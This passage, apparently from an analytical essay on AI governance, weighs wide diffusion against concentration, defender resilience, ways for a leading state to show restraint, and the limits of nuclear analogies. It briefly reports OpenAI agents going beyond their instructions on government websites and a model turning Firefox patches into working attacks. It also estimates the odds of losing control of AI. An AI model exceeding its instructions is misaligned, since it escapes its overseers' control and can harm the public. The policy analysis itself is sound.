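A small lead could also grow. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is a year ahead stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth keeps speeding up, the proportional gap widens even though both follow the same path. Suppose, as an extreme example, that an economy's output doubles every time the number of years left before some date halves. When the follower has ten years left and the leader nine, the leader produces 11 per cent more. When the follower has two years left and the leader one, the leader produces twice as much. No real economy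 could follow this path to the end, but a few years of it would turn a modest lead into dominance.

Spreading AI widely would give a would-be dictator more armed opponents abroad. It would not necessarily protect the dictator's own citizens, because any government can use an open-weight model to run its police, and no developer could cut it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold those in charge accountable. Courts and legislatures can do that whether there are three developers or three hundred, but they would have the most trouble examining a single government project protected by military secrecy.

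### Does wide access help the defenders?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose heavy restrictions mainly because they expect them to fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that nuclear controls worked, at great cost, because every bomb needs material that is hard to obtain. But the methods for building AI are well known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep AI from everyone dangerous, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheap could defeat these controls.

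*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover, as the main answer to catastrophic risks. Its best example is software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing. The American government tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but later gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

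Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers get the same tools and often have the easier job. The operator of a power grid must find and fix every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Some of the grid's software may be years out of date because the grid cannot stop for repairs or the supplier has gone out of business. A new germ, similarly, may spread long before anyone has a vaccine.

Events support their point about repairs. When WannaCry disrupted English hospitals in 2017, many computers still lacked a patch that Microsoft had issued two months earlier. GLM 5.3 also turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had treated frequently updated browsers as a safer case.

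The argument about disease is less one-sided. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and fear what a similar group could do with AI advice. But the cult had also tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

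The two sides disagree more about how to use the next few months than about whether to restrict new models during them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting a new model for a short time may help defenders prepare, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that non-proliferation is not a permanent solution and want governments to use the time to protect infrastructure. But a plan for open access depends on somebody building resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government has done little of this. The case for spreading AI is fairly strong for software that can be repaired quickly. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone create a pandemic, because the attack might come only once.

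### Making restraint believable

A country leading in AI that meant no harm would still have to convince its rivals of this, or they might attack before its advantage became overwhelming. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. Breaking a promise that would do the United States serious harm today may do it almost none once AI has made it far stronger. The country's intentions may also change, because a new president takes office or because the present one finds dominance within reach.

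Many familiar ways for a country to show good faith fail. Spending a large sum does not prove peaceful intentions, because an aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend it too. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a country that no longer needs partners loses little from a bad reputation.

Patell and Guest see more promise in an investment that the leader recovers only by behaving well. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. The Acheson-Lilienthal planners had a similar idea when they proposed scattering atomic plants among several countries. Placing chips abroad would also avoid the main defect of Baruch's terms, under which the United States would have given up its bombs last. But the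 chips would have to be worth more than the gains from conquest, and the United States might take them back by force.

The leader could also make aggression technically harder. Its engineers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A rival would then have to verify that the safeguards worked, that nobody had removed them and that the leader had no secret systems without them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's conditions suggests that the American government would resist such safeguards, since a model that refused some of its orders would presumably alarm it more than those conditions did.

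Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, the same chance that the United States would get it first, and the same chance that the United States would then use that advantage to destroy others. The combined danger is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. If reassurance cuts the chance of destructive use to 20 per cent, the danger falls to 5 per cent. A rival that would attack only above 10 per cent would now hold back. If it had been certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would have left the danger at 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why modest measures might be enough while the technology's power is still in doubt, and why waiting makes the task harder.

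History gives only limited grounds for hope that rivals will trust a leading state's restraint. Four years without an atomic attack did not convince Stalin that the United States had accepted a norm against using the bomb. Successive presidents rewrote the rules on drone strikes, so a rival would have good reason to doubt that one administration's restraint would bind the next.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

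Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison is useful in several ways even if the two technologies are not closely alike. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. These uses give good reason to study the history but little reason to copy its institutions. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates conditions for coordinating on AI as worse than those in successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions, but these are one author's qualitative ratings.

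AI, unlike nerve gas, is useful for almost everything. Countries that gave up nerve gas lost nothing their farms or hospitals needed, but a country without advanced AI could fall behind in farming and medicine. A club would therefore have to give outsiders generous access. If that access ran through its members' computers, the members could cut it off in a dispute, so outsiders would still have a reason to build their own AI.

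Copying also makes a mistaken release permanent. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Starting with few holders and allowing more later is therefore easier than doing the reverse.

Private companies build the leading models, which may make rules on AI easier to enforce. Even a country far behind in AI can fine a foreign company that breaks its laws, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, while governments often break treaties without penalty. But rivals may not see much difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the British laboratory DeepMind and its American owner Google, as an extension of American state power.

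Unlike a weapon, an AI system may act against its holder's wishes. OpenAI's agents did so in 2026 when they went beyond their instructions on government websites. Taboos and threats of retaliation work by influencing the holder's decisions, so they cannot restrain a system that the holder does not control. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

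If losing control of AI even once would be catastrophic, the danger depends on both how many developers there are and how careful each one is. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the combined risk is 9.6 per cent, slightly less than that of a single developer with a 10 per cent chance. Concentration therefore reduces the danger only if it does not make the remaining developer much more careless. A sole developer would have less reason to hurry, but if it worked in secret, outsiders would be less likely to notice its mistakes. The Soviet Union had almost no competition in large-scale germ warfare when anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and its officials blamed contaminated meat.
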